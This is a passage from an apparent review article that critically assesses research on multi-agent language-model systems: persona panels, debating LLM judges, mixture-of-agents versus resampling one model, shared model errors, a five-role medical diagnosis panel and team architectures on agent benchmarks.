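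Choosing the personas more carefully did not help. Upravitelev and colleagues searched for the best small team and found a team of eight persona-model combinations that scored 82.0% in cross-validation on the development items. On the test items, this team scored 70.5%, one item better than the full vote. Naik and colleagues also used a search, on 200 labelled examples, to find their proof-checking prompts, but their gains carried over to other benchmarks, possibly because a faulty step in a proof is a more stable target than readers' sense of similarity.

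### Graders who discuss a text

Persona panels can also grade the output of other models. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has agents in roles such as a critic, a psychologist, a scientist and a member of the general public compare two answers to an open-ended question. The agents take turns, read each other's comments, and vote at the end.

In one example, two assistants give similar advice on dealing with stress. The first agent prefers the second assistant's answer because it is more detailed. The next agent points out that the first assistant's answer is more concise and asks whether the extra detail makes the second more helpful. A third agent considers the answers equally good. After another round, the debate ends in a tie, which matches the human verdict.

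The main test compared verdicts on 80 questions with the majority verdict of three human annotators. A single ChatGPT grader and a pair of debaters with identical roles each agreed with the human majority on 53.8% of the questions, while a pair with different roles agreed on 60.0%. Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential, but the gain amounts to five questions. With GPT-4, the gain over a single grader was two questions (61.3% to 63.8%).

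The identical-role control was also unusually weak. All agents ran at temperature zero, so copies with the same role had almost no source of variety except the conversation. Different roles may only have replaced the variety that random sampling usually supplies. A vote among several plain graders at a higher temperature would have tested this.

Later tests of the method are mostly unfavourable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped. It used easy pairs, with answers from models of very different ability, and hard pairs, with both answers from a single model.

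| Share of pairs with contradictory verdicts | Single judge | ChatEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, easy pairs | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, hard pairs | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, easy pairs | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, hard pairs | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Debate made the judge less consistent in three of the four comparisons. The exception is doubtful, because the paper's main results report 41.3% for the same single judge on the hard pairs, and by that figure debate did worse there too. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking did not help. Writing one set of grading criteria per question and reusing it for every pair reduced contradictions by 16.1% in relative terms, so fixed criteria may be more useful to a grader than a second persona.

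Across thirteen models, those that gave more contradictory judgments also made more errors on questions with known labels. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested a version with two roles, a member of the public and a critic. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they changed features that should not affect it, such as the order or length of the answers. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were reordered fell from 77.2% before the debate to 69.6% after one exchange. When one answer was padded, the share fell from 73.6% to 65.4%. Further rounds made little difference. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, which may have made sound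 verdicts less stable. Neither retest compared different roles with identical ones, so the results are stronger evidence against this form of debate than against the roles themselves.

Newer studies of judging panels have mixed results. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three agents based on one model decide whether evidence supported a claim. The panel was reliably better than a single judge on two datasets and worse on one, with no clear difference on three. The panel and the single judge used different model variants, so the debate may not have caused these differences. Second-round arguments added little that was new. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that deliberation improved accuracy in diverse panels and lowered it in homogeneous ones.

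### Training one model to reason from several roles

A developer can also train a model to consider several viewpoints within one response. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments with longer reasoning on subjective questions were described earlier, did this with a method called MultiRole-R1. The model proposes roles with conflicting opinions and answers several times in each role. A filter keeps the reasoning that leads to each role's most common answer, and a script joins the reasoning of three roles into one text. After training on 2,700 such texts, the model undergoes reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and varied language.

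The team applied this to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training raised their accuracy by an average of 14.1 points on the three kinds of question it used: ambiguous questions about social groups, international opinion surveys and ethical dilemmas. Accuracy rose by 7.64 points on four kinds not used in training.

Much of this gain did not require training. Making the untrained models continue thinking from the perspectives of additional roles closed about half of the gap on the three training tasks, leaving MultiRole-R1 about seven points ahead. The reward for varied language contributed little, since removing it while keeping the rest of the training lowered the average on these tasks by about one point.

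No control received the same training on reasoning without roles, so the remaining gain could come from extra training of any kind. This is more plausible because accuracy also rose by an average of 5.78 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition where a stakeholder's point of view should not matter. A suitable control would be trained on three ordinary solutions from one model, joined together, much as Kim and colleagues compared dialogues with monologues.

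The benchmarks also define a correct answer in two ways. For the opinion surveys and a set of questions about cultural norms, each role has its own reference answer, so the same option can be right for someone from one country and wrong for someone from another. The other benchmarks have one reference answer for everyone and take a majority vote of the roles' answers. The 14-point gain therefore mixes two abilities: giving different groups their own answers, and finding one answer that all of them should accept. On the surveys, the trained models still scored only 49% to 54%.

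### When the reference is a majority of human labels

The story benchmark has one reference answer per item, but annotators often disagreed about what the answer should be. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.33. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator would match an ideal label 78% of the time, and that the published labels would match it at most 89% of the time. By that estimate, a system that always gave the ideal label would score at most 89%. The winning entry did as well as a single annotator.

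That estimate assumes that every item has an ideal label. Suppose instead that 60% of competent readers would choose story A and 40% story B, both for good reasons. The majority vote of three annotators would then be A in 64.8% of cases. A panel that always identified the more popular reading would be marked wrong on about 35% of such items. A persona that represented the other 40% of readers would be marked wrong on about 65%, although its reading is legitimate.

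This makes error correlation harder to interpret. The practitioners' errors may be less correlated because they made different mistakes, or because they held different defensible views that the labels left out. A majority vote discards both. Upravitelev and colleagues argue for preserving several interpretations, but their merge rule returns only one, and their accuracy score doesn't measure whether the others were worth keeping.

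The feminist literary critic persona had the lowest average accuracy of the 31, at 63.6%. When the other practitioners' responses mentioned "gender roles", they matched the label only 42.0% of the time, compared with 66.2% otherwise. Upravitelev and colleagues acknowledge that attention to gender may have distracted the model from what makes two plots similar, or may have led to valid readings that few annotators shared. The stories that prompt such vocabulary may also be harder to compare. Separating these explanations would require looking at the individual human judgments.

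In ChatEval, individual annotators matched the human majority 71.7% of the time on average, well above any of the model graders, but each annotator's own vote helped form that majority. If three people guessed at random among "first", "second" and "tie", each would match their majority about 56% of the time, while an outsider who also guessed would match it only 26% of the time. A fairer human baseline would score each annotator only against other people's votes.

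### Reporting the spread

A panel could report how its votes divide and why, instead of returning only a verdict. In the stress example, a tie tells the user little. It would be more useful to know that one answer suits someone who wants quick advice and the other someone looking for a range of techniques. (The merged answers of Multi-expert Prompting keep some of this information, but not the number of agents behind each view.)

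As with self-consistency on arithmetic, a divided vote is a sign that the answer may be wrong. In a sample of 100 story items, Kawada and Holyoak's system was right 85% of the time when at least seven of its eight votes agreed, and 67% when a more divided vote led to further sampling and then a majority. Upravitelev and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on items where a persona's repeated runs agreed (a correlation of 0.53), while the personas' reported confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.10). Items that split a panel evenly could therefore be sent to a person. This doesn't require personas, since Kawada and Holyoak got the same benefit from a single prompt.

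Reading the split as an estimate of human opinion is riskier. On Qwen and Gemma, personas agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, with an alpha of about 0.72, so a panel on either model would understate human disagreement. On gpt-oss-20b, alpha was 0.49, closer to the human figure, but that model's answers were often little better than guesses. A panel can disagree as much as people do, but about different items. The split also depends on how many critics and taxi drivers the designer chose to include, so if 20 of 31 personas prefer story A, that does not mean 65% of readers would.

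A proper test of such a panel compares its distribution of answers with people's answers to the same item. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), researchers have done this for opinion surveys, but studies of text annotation still score persona judges against a group's average or individual annotators. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) takes a step towards more realistic panels by basing each persona's ratings of software interfaces on documented evidence instead of a short character description. For the story task, Hatzel and colleagues have published the individual labels and the annotators' comments. Each item has only two or three labels, which can show whether a panel disagrees on the same stories as people do, but estimating the share of readers who hold each view would take many more.

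## Mixing different models or resampling the best one

Using different models instead of different prompts can also make agents fail on different questions. But models are rarely equally good, and each answer from a weaker model takes the place of another sample from the strongest one. A fair test therefore compares a mixed team with the same number of answers from its best model.

### Mixture-of-agents, layer by layer

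Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for mixing in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Their system calls models in three layers. In the first, six open models (the proposers) answer the user's request separately. A script puts all six answers into a new prompt, and in the second layer each model uses that prompt to write a new answer. In the third, a single model (the aggregator) uses the second set of answers to write the final one. The merging prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to write a refined reply instead of copying. The full system takes thirteen calls, and a two-layer version that skips the middle layer takes seven.

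The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests typical of real users. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is a win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. In 2024 the three-layer system scored 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4o at 57.5%, although none of its six models scored above 51.3% alone. Adding more layers doesn't reliably help. *RMoA* (2025) reports that, with each of four models, standard mixture-of-agents got worse on MATH as layers were added. *ReM-MoA* (2026) reports that the performance of earlier versions levels off or declines as they grow.

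To test whether model variety mattered, Wang and colleagues also ran the seven-call version with all six proposals sampled from one model. It scored 56.7%, against 61.3% with six different models, and they concluded that different models contribute more. But the repeated model seems to have been Qwen1.5-110B, because the same 56.7% appears under its name in another of their comparisons. In that comparison, WizardLM, the strongest of the six on its own, scored 63.8% when it was repeated as the only proposer, which is higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

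### Six samples from the strongest model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, based a method called Self-MoA on this case. It keeps the merging prompt but takes every proposal from the strongest available model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, six WizardLM samples merged by Qwen1.5-110B scored 65.7%, while proposals from six different models merged by the same aggregator scored 59.1%, with seven calls in each version. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, so resampling it gained about twice as much as mixing models did.

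AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences, so Li and colleagues also used three benchmarks with known answers: MATH, a corrected version of MMLU, and CRUX, in which the model predicts the input or output of short Python functions. They chose three small models, each strongest on one benchmark: Qwen2-7B on MMLU, DeepSeek-Coder on CRUX, and Qwen2-Math on MATH. They then tried 13 mixtures of the three in the six proposer slots.

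| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six samples from the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Samples from the best model, merged by that model | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Resampling beat every mixture on every benchmark, though only by a tenth of a point on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, even one answer from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures, which used seven calls each. Resampling was not much better than that single answer on MATH, where Qwen2-Math merged only three of its own samples because of its short context window. When the general-purpose Qwen2-7B merged the samples instead, resampling was worse than the single answer. Merging can evidently reduce accuracy when the aggregator is weaker at the task than the proposers.

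### What quality and diversity are each worth

Li and colleagues then estimated how much a merged answer depends on the quality of the proposals and how much on their diversity. They built about 70 sets of proposals per benchmark by varying the models and the sampling temperature, and fitted the equation

accuracy after merging = α × quality + β × diversity + γ.

Quality is the average accuracy of the six proposers. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct answers in a set, so six near-copies score about 1 and six unrelated answers about 6. The researchers put both measures on the same scale by expressing them in standard deviations from the mean across the 70 sets. If two sets are equally diverse but one is one standard deviation higher in quality, that set should score 4.72 points higher on MATH after merging.

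| Benchmark | Points per standard deviation of quality (α) | Points per standard deviation of diversity (β) | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 0.60 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 0.72 |

Both coefficients are positive on all three benchmarks, so diversity is useful in itself, and mixing does worse when it lowers quality too much. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the drop in quality that would cancel the benefit of raising diversity by one standard deviation. It is 0.31 standard deviations on CRUX and more than twice that on MMLU. The equation accounts for between 69% and 77% of the variation in merged accuracy.

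A designer can't assume these ratios hold for other teams. The three specialists differ widely in accuracy (from 54% to 70% on MATH), so one standard deviation of quality is a large difference in this sample. Among evenly matched models, the standard deviation would be smaller, and so would the coefficient for quality. The Vendi score also measures how much the answers differ as texts, and two agents can word an answer differently but make the same mistake. Part of the variation in diversity came from changing the temperature rather than the model.

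### Knowing which model is best

The larger wins for resampling assume that the user knows which model is best for each task. Li and colleagues removed this knowledge by mixing the three benchmarks in equal parts without identifying each question's source. DeepSeek-Coder was then the best single choice because it had the highest average accuracy, and six samples from it scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 model mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other eleven did worse. When the system could use the best model for each question's benchmark, resampling scored 62.73%, or 63.81% if that model also merged the samples. The 3.8-point average advantage in the paper's abstract is the gap between 63.81% and the best mixture's score.

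The two wins for mixing are tiny and are the best of 13 attempts. But even choosing DeepSeek-Coder required scores on all three tasks. Someone who picked one of the three models blindly could easily have done worse than a mixture.

Choosing the best model for each question is easier when the models are specialists. A simple program could tell a maths problem from a Python function and send each to the right model. Choosing among current general-purpose models is harder. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) trained three programs to choose among 15 models for each question in a blend of maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The best program scored 90.6%, while always using the best overall model scored 90.1%. In a fourth attempt, GPT-5 mini read a summary of every model's strengths and chose that same model every time. The wording of a question apparently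 reveals little about which strong model will get it right.

Mixing can be a reasonable choice when two models are evenly matched and it isn't clear which one to resample. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B score 66.4% and 66.2% alone. Three samples from each, merged by Qwen, scored 70.7%, compared with 71.3% for six samples from Llama and 69.0% for six from Qwen. Li and colleagues count this as another win for resampling, but nobody could have predicted from the 0.2-point gap that Llama would be the better proposer. The mixture beat the average of the two alternatives by 0.6 points.

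Another test added a second model after the system had merged 30 samples from Qwen. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about two points, while adding DeepSeek-Coder, which scores five points lower than Qwen on MMLU, reduced it by more than 1.5. Wunderlich and colleagues found that weak members also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro. Their system with three 70-billion-parameter proposers and two 8-billion-parameter ones scored 67.5%, compared with 70.1% for the system with only the three large proposers.

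### The case for debate among different models

Supporters of mixing argue that copies of one model gain little from an exchange, whereas models trained on different data can contribute information that resampling would not. After mostly negative results from tests of debate among copies, Zhang and colleagues proposed mixed models as the remedy. Their method, Heter-MAD, generates each reply in a debate with either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random, and leaves the rest of the debate unchanged. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks. Exchange-of-Thought, the one method not described above, gives three agents different working styles and checks their confidence.

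| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du's protocol | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models in Du's protocol gives a relative gain of 6.4% over the average of the two unmixed debates. Compared with the better unmixed debate, the gain is 2.4 points, and results for the other three methods range from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 1.7. As expected from the argument for mixing, the mixed debates did well on questions that only one of the models could solve when debating its own copies.

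Zhang and colleagues' second comparison is with a single agent reasoning step by step, again averaged over the two models, and mixed debate under Du's protocol is 5.8% better. But GPT-4o-mini alone, reasoning step by step, averages about 77.0% over the same nine benchmarks, slightly above the best mixed debate, with one call instead of about six. With self-consistency, it averages 80.4% on the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, against 80.0% for the mixed debate. The agents under Du's protocol were not told to reason step by step, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved mixed debates too. The results support mixing models in a debate, but they don't support using a debate instead of a vote over the better model's answers.

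An older system, *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), seemed to show a larger benefit. It uses a "round table" of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. For up to three rounds, each model then reads everyone's answers, grouped by conclusion, and their confidences. It also reads a few examples of human explanations that had corrected another model's mistakes. The final vote gives more weight to confident answers, after adjusting for the models' tendency to overstate their confidence.

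On 100 StrategyQA questions, a team of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 scored 79.0%, while three copies of ChatGPT using the same procedure scored 72.2%. This 6.8-point difference was larger than the effect of removing any other part of the method. But ChatGPT was the weakest of the three models on these questions, scoring 67.3% alone, compared with 69.3% for Bard and 73.7% for Claude 2. Replacing two copies of ChatGPT with the other models therefore made the team stronger as well as more diverse, so three copies of Claude 2 would have been the better control.

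The self-consistency baseline has the same weakness, because it used only ChatGPT. Voting raised ChatGPT's score on StrategyQA by 6.0 points, and a similar gain for Claude 2 would have taken it to about 79.7%, level with the full round table. The case for mixing is stronger on questions about dates, where ReConcile scored 86.7%, eight points above Claude 2 alone, while voting raised ChatGPT's score by less than two points. A ReConcile variant that replaced one of the models with GPT-4, making it the strongest member, scored 87.7% on StrategyQA. A debate among three copies of GPT-4 scored 83.7%, a difference of four questions out of 100.

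### Whether the merge rule decides the matter

Wang's and Li's experiments both merged answers by written synthesis. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that mixed teams need a judge that picks one answer instead. They write the expected quality of the output as

s × (quality of the team's best answer) + (1 − s) × (average quality of its answers),

where s is 1 for a judge that always finds the best answer and 0 for one that picks at random. Suppose the strongest model's answers are worth 70 marks on average. A mixed team's answers average only 60, but the best of its three is usually worth 80. The team then beats the strongest model only if s exceeds (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. On this account, mixing pays when the judge is good enough, and synthesis behaves like a judge with an s of about zero.

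The experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, such as debugging code, writing fiction and summarising reports. The mixed team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judge models compared each team's output with a single answer from Opus, counting a tie as half a win. Because three of these judges had also selected the winning answers, the researchers repeated the evaluation with judges that had played no part in the selection.

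| Team and merge rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges pick an answer | 81% | 61% |
| Mixed team, members vote for an answer | 50% | 51% |
| Mixed team, written synthesis | 18% | 31% |
| Three Opus samples, judges pick an answer | 51% | 50% |

The drop from 81% to 61% shows how much the overlap between judges had inflated the result. The remaining advantage may not come from mixing either. The baseline was always Opus, so if the judges preferred GPT-5.4 or Gemini on many tasks, a single answer from either model would also have beaten it. The study never tested them alone. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate, to 73% with the independent judges. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot, but an idiosyncrasy in the judges' preferences is at least as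 plausible.

The merge rule also doesn't explain why the earlier papers disagree. Maryanskyy and colleagues write that neither paper had varied the rule, but Wang and colleagues did compare synthesis with a model that picked one of the proposals, and synthesis clearly won. Maryanskyy and colleagues may have found the opposite because they used Claude Sonnet to merge answers from stronger models, much as Qwen2-7B had to merge the maths specialist's answers in Li's experiment.

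A weaker synthesizer can still help if it has a skill that the proposers lack. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well about chess but had trouble following the instructions for playing a game. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the final response, every game ran to its natural end, and the win rate rose well above that of the reasoning models alone. Teams of only models without reasoning training also completed their games, but never beat an opponent that moved at random.

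### How often different models fail together

Several recent studies measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, almost ten points above the average model, but four models scored higher on their own, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The strongest models agreed most with one another, regardless of developer. Claude Opus, for instance, answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee different errors.

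At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule can recover it. However, as with yes-or-no questions, high coverage is weak evidence of knowledge here, because each question has only four options. If 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

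An experiment by Chen shows how much the answer format matters. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their answers, there were ten (12.7%) that no model got right. On MATH-500, which also has no options, a larger pool of 67 models produced no correct answer to 5.2% of the problems. The best model scored 83.6% there, so even a perfect judge choosing among the models' answers could have added only about 11 points.

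Pairwise error correlations don't determine how often all the models in a team fail on the same question. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with the errors of any two independent. If the number of wrong models is always even, and all such combinations are equally likely, the three never fail together. If the number is always odd, with the combinations again equally likely, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, even though the errors of any two are still independent. On MATH-500, joint failure was about 2.5 times as common as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. A designer therefore has to count joint failures on a set of graded questions.

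### Choosing a team by its diversity

A vote can correct only errors that the majority doesn't share, so it seems natural to choose models by a diversity score. Kim (2026) tested five such scores in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, using all 31,900 possible teams of two, three or four models from a pool of 30. The models answered 356 questions from MMLU-Pro.

Among the 4,060 teams of three, a majority vote beat the best member in 9.98% of cases. This comparison favors the best member, because Kim identified it using the same questions on which it was compared with the vote. When the best member was chosen on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the vote won in 18.7% of cases. In every team, some member correctly answered questions that the best one missed, but the vote rarely scored higher as a result.

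Kim's strict diversity score is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Its rank correlation with the models' average error rate was 0.991, so the team with the highest score is nearly the least accurate. Teams with higher scores gained less from voting (a correlation of −0.65). After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best and the average member, the correlation became +0.34, but a more flexible adjustment reduced it to +0.09, so the score offers little reliable guidance for choosing a team.

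A simple identity explains part of the problem. For two models,

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If they share 15 errors, they disagree on ten questions, counting only those where one is right and the other wrong, and if they share five, they disagree on 30. When accuracy is fixed, the number of shared errors therefore determines the number of disagreements, and vice versa. When accuracy varies, a team can disagree more simply because one of its members is worse.

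Of the five measures, only shared errors predicted voting gains in the same direction under every adjustment. Among teams of similar accuracy, those whose members were more often wrong together gained less (−0.43 on MMLU-Pro and −0.55 on TruthfulQA). The effect was much weaker on hard questions, at around −0.2, and nearly vanished in a pool of Chinese models. Shared errors predicted which new teams would beat their best member only slightly better than chance. Kim therefore presents the measure as a way to diagnose why votes fall short, not as a way to choose winning teams.

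### Equally good models with different errors

Chen's experiments include the closest current test of mixing models against resampling one at an equal number of answers. When teams of three were drawn from a pool of 15 models, their votes scored on average ten points below the team's best member on MMLU-Pro and two points below it on an easier blend of questions. Most teams combined models of very different ability, so two weaker members could outvote a strong one.

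Chen then restricted the comparison to six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared three answers from different models with three samples from the best one. The error correlation was 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between different models. The effective-votes formula counts three samples from the best model as about 1.2 independent votes and three answers from different models as about 1.6. The mixed team scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 random divisions of the samples that Chen tried, by 1.0 to 5.0 points.

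This advantage is real but small, and it depends on finding models that are similarly accurate but fail on different questions. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the lead was 2.0 points and no longer statistically significant. A difference this small would be easy to miss in the 23-model study by Ferreira and colleagues, where mixed teams of strong models roughly matched nine samples from the best one.

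## Agents with different jobs: a diagnostic panel and six agent benchmarks

In the experiments above, every agent tried to answer the whole question, and a merge rule combined the answers. A team can also divide the work, so that one agent searches company filings while another reads the news, or one proposes a medical test and another checks its price. These agents have different jobs rather than different points of view, and there may be no set of complete answers to vote on.

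The jury arithmetic doesn't apply to a team whose agents do different jobs. If three independent agents each answer a question with 90% accuracy, their majority is right 97% of the time. If each instead performs one of three steps with 90% accuracy, and all three steps must be right, the result is right only 73% of the time. One agent that performed all three steps equally well would also score 73%, so dividing the work has no benefit in itself. It helps if agents do narrower jobs better or cover more material in parallel, and hurts if they lose information when they hand work over.

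### Five doctors played by one model

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis in which one model plays five doctors with different jobs. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and suggests tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

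The benchmark consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient. A gatekeeper model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. If the file lacks a requested test result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one. A judge model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and a program adds up the cost of visits ($300 each) and tests. Most evaluations instead give the model the complete case at the start. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) also criticise this approach as unlike clinical practice.

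One published transcript concerns a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans showed thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel asked fifteen questions about her symptoms, medicines, family and earlier scans. It then listed three possible diagnoses: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues) and lymphoma. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease but that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved that test and two other cheap ones.

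The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease became the leading diagnosis. The panel ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation common in that disease, and all three results supported the diagnosis. When asked whether it was sure, the system repeated the diagnosis, which was correct.

The gatekeeper, which had access to the diagnosis, had made up the IgG4, biopsy and X-ray results. Invented results may be more clear-cut than real ones. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic, and agreed that none revealed the diagnosis. Any remaining help from the gatekeeper was also available to a model working without the panel.

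### Roles, checks or computation

Nori and colleagues compared several versions of the panel with the same model, OpenAI's o3, under a plain prompt.

| System, using o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing | 85.5% | $7,184 |

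The single panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than the plain prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 40% reduction in cost was significant. With o3, then, the panel clearly made diagnosis cheaper but may not have made it more accurate. Weaker models benefited more, and the average gain in accuracy across all the models tested was 11 points. (The comparison with human doctors, who scored 20%, reveals little about the panel, because o3 with the plain prompt also scored far higher than they did.)

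The cost comparison has a weakness. The plain prompt told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis but did not mention cost, while the panel had a member whose whole job was to save money. A single agent told to prefer cheap tests would have been a better control, and might have achieved much of the saving.

The procedure for ordering tests also affects cost, even when the roles stay the same. The panel could normally order up to three tests at once, while the plain prompt allowed any number. When the same five doctors had to wait for each result before ordering the next test, their average cost on the 56 most recent cases fell by about a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991, and their accuracy stayed at 83.9%.

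Extra computation probably explains part of the best score. Running several panels and choosing among their diagnoses solved about eleven more cases than running one panel, roughly the same gain as one panel made over the plain prompt. The paper has no control that applies the same selection to several plain runs of o3. Nori and colleagues did not match the systems' computation, but they note that model calls cost only about $0.15 per case. For a hospital, comparing the systems at equal spending on tests would be more relevant than comparing them at equal tokens, and even with several panels, the tests cost less than those in one plain run.

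All the variants keep the five doctors and restrict only questions, tests or spending. Nori and colleagues credit particular roles after reading individual cases, including one in which a patient had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. With the plain prompt, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel considered poisoning from the start, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The case illustrates how careful questioning can save money, but a single agent prompted to list several causes before ordering tests might have asked the same question.

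In the transcript, each doctor contributes only a line or two within one message, much as in Solo Performance Prompting. The roles may therefore work mainly as a checklist for a single line of reasoning. That would fit the larger gains for weaker models, which are more likely to skip a step unless prompted to take it.

Later work has not yet settled the question. *GraphDx* (2026) uses MAI-DxO as a baseline on 400 cases, but its ablation covers the structured medical knowledge and inference engine of its own system, not the components of MAI-DxO. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that panels of models from different companies beat panels from one company, which is a benefit of mixing models rather than dividing jobs.

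### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which they revised in 2026 and published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures. The tasks take many steps and require tools, for example to search the web or edit files.

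The single agent has full access to its own history. In the independent architecture, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised architecture, three agents exchange messages over three rounds and form a consensus. In the centralised one, an orchestrator assigns subtasks to three other agents, checks what they return and can send them back to work for up to five rounds. The hybrid architecture adds direct messages between those agents. Only the centralised and hybrid teams have a member whose job is to divide the work.

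The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for three of the team architectures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
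| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |

The largest gain was 28 percentage points (from 34.9% to 63.1%), and the largest loss was 40 (from 56.8% to 17.0%). Across all benchmarks and team architectures, the average relative change was −0.3%. No team architecture beat the single agent on average in software development, even though that work seems natural to divide. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together do worse than one alone.

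Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to how easily the tasks divide. In a financial analysis of a merger, one agent can follow the news and regulators, another can read company filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. None has to wait for the others. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. To make a wall out of diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

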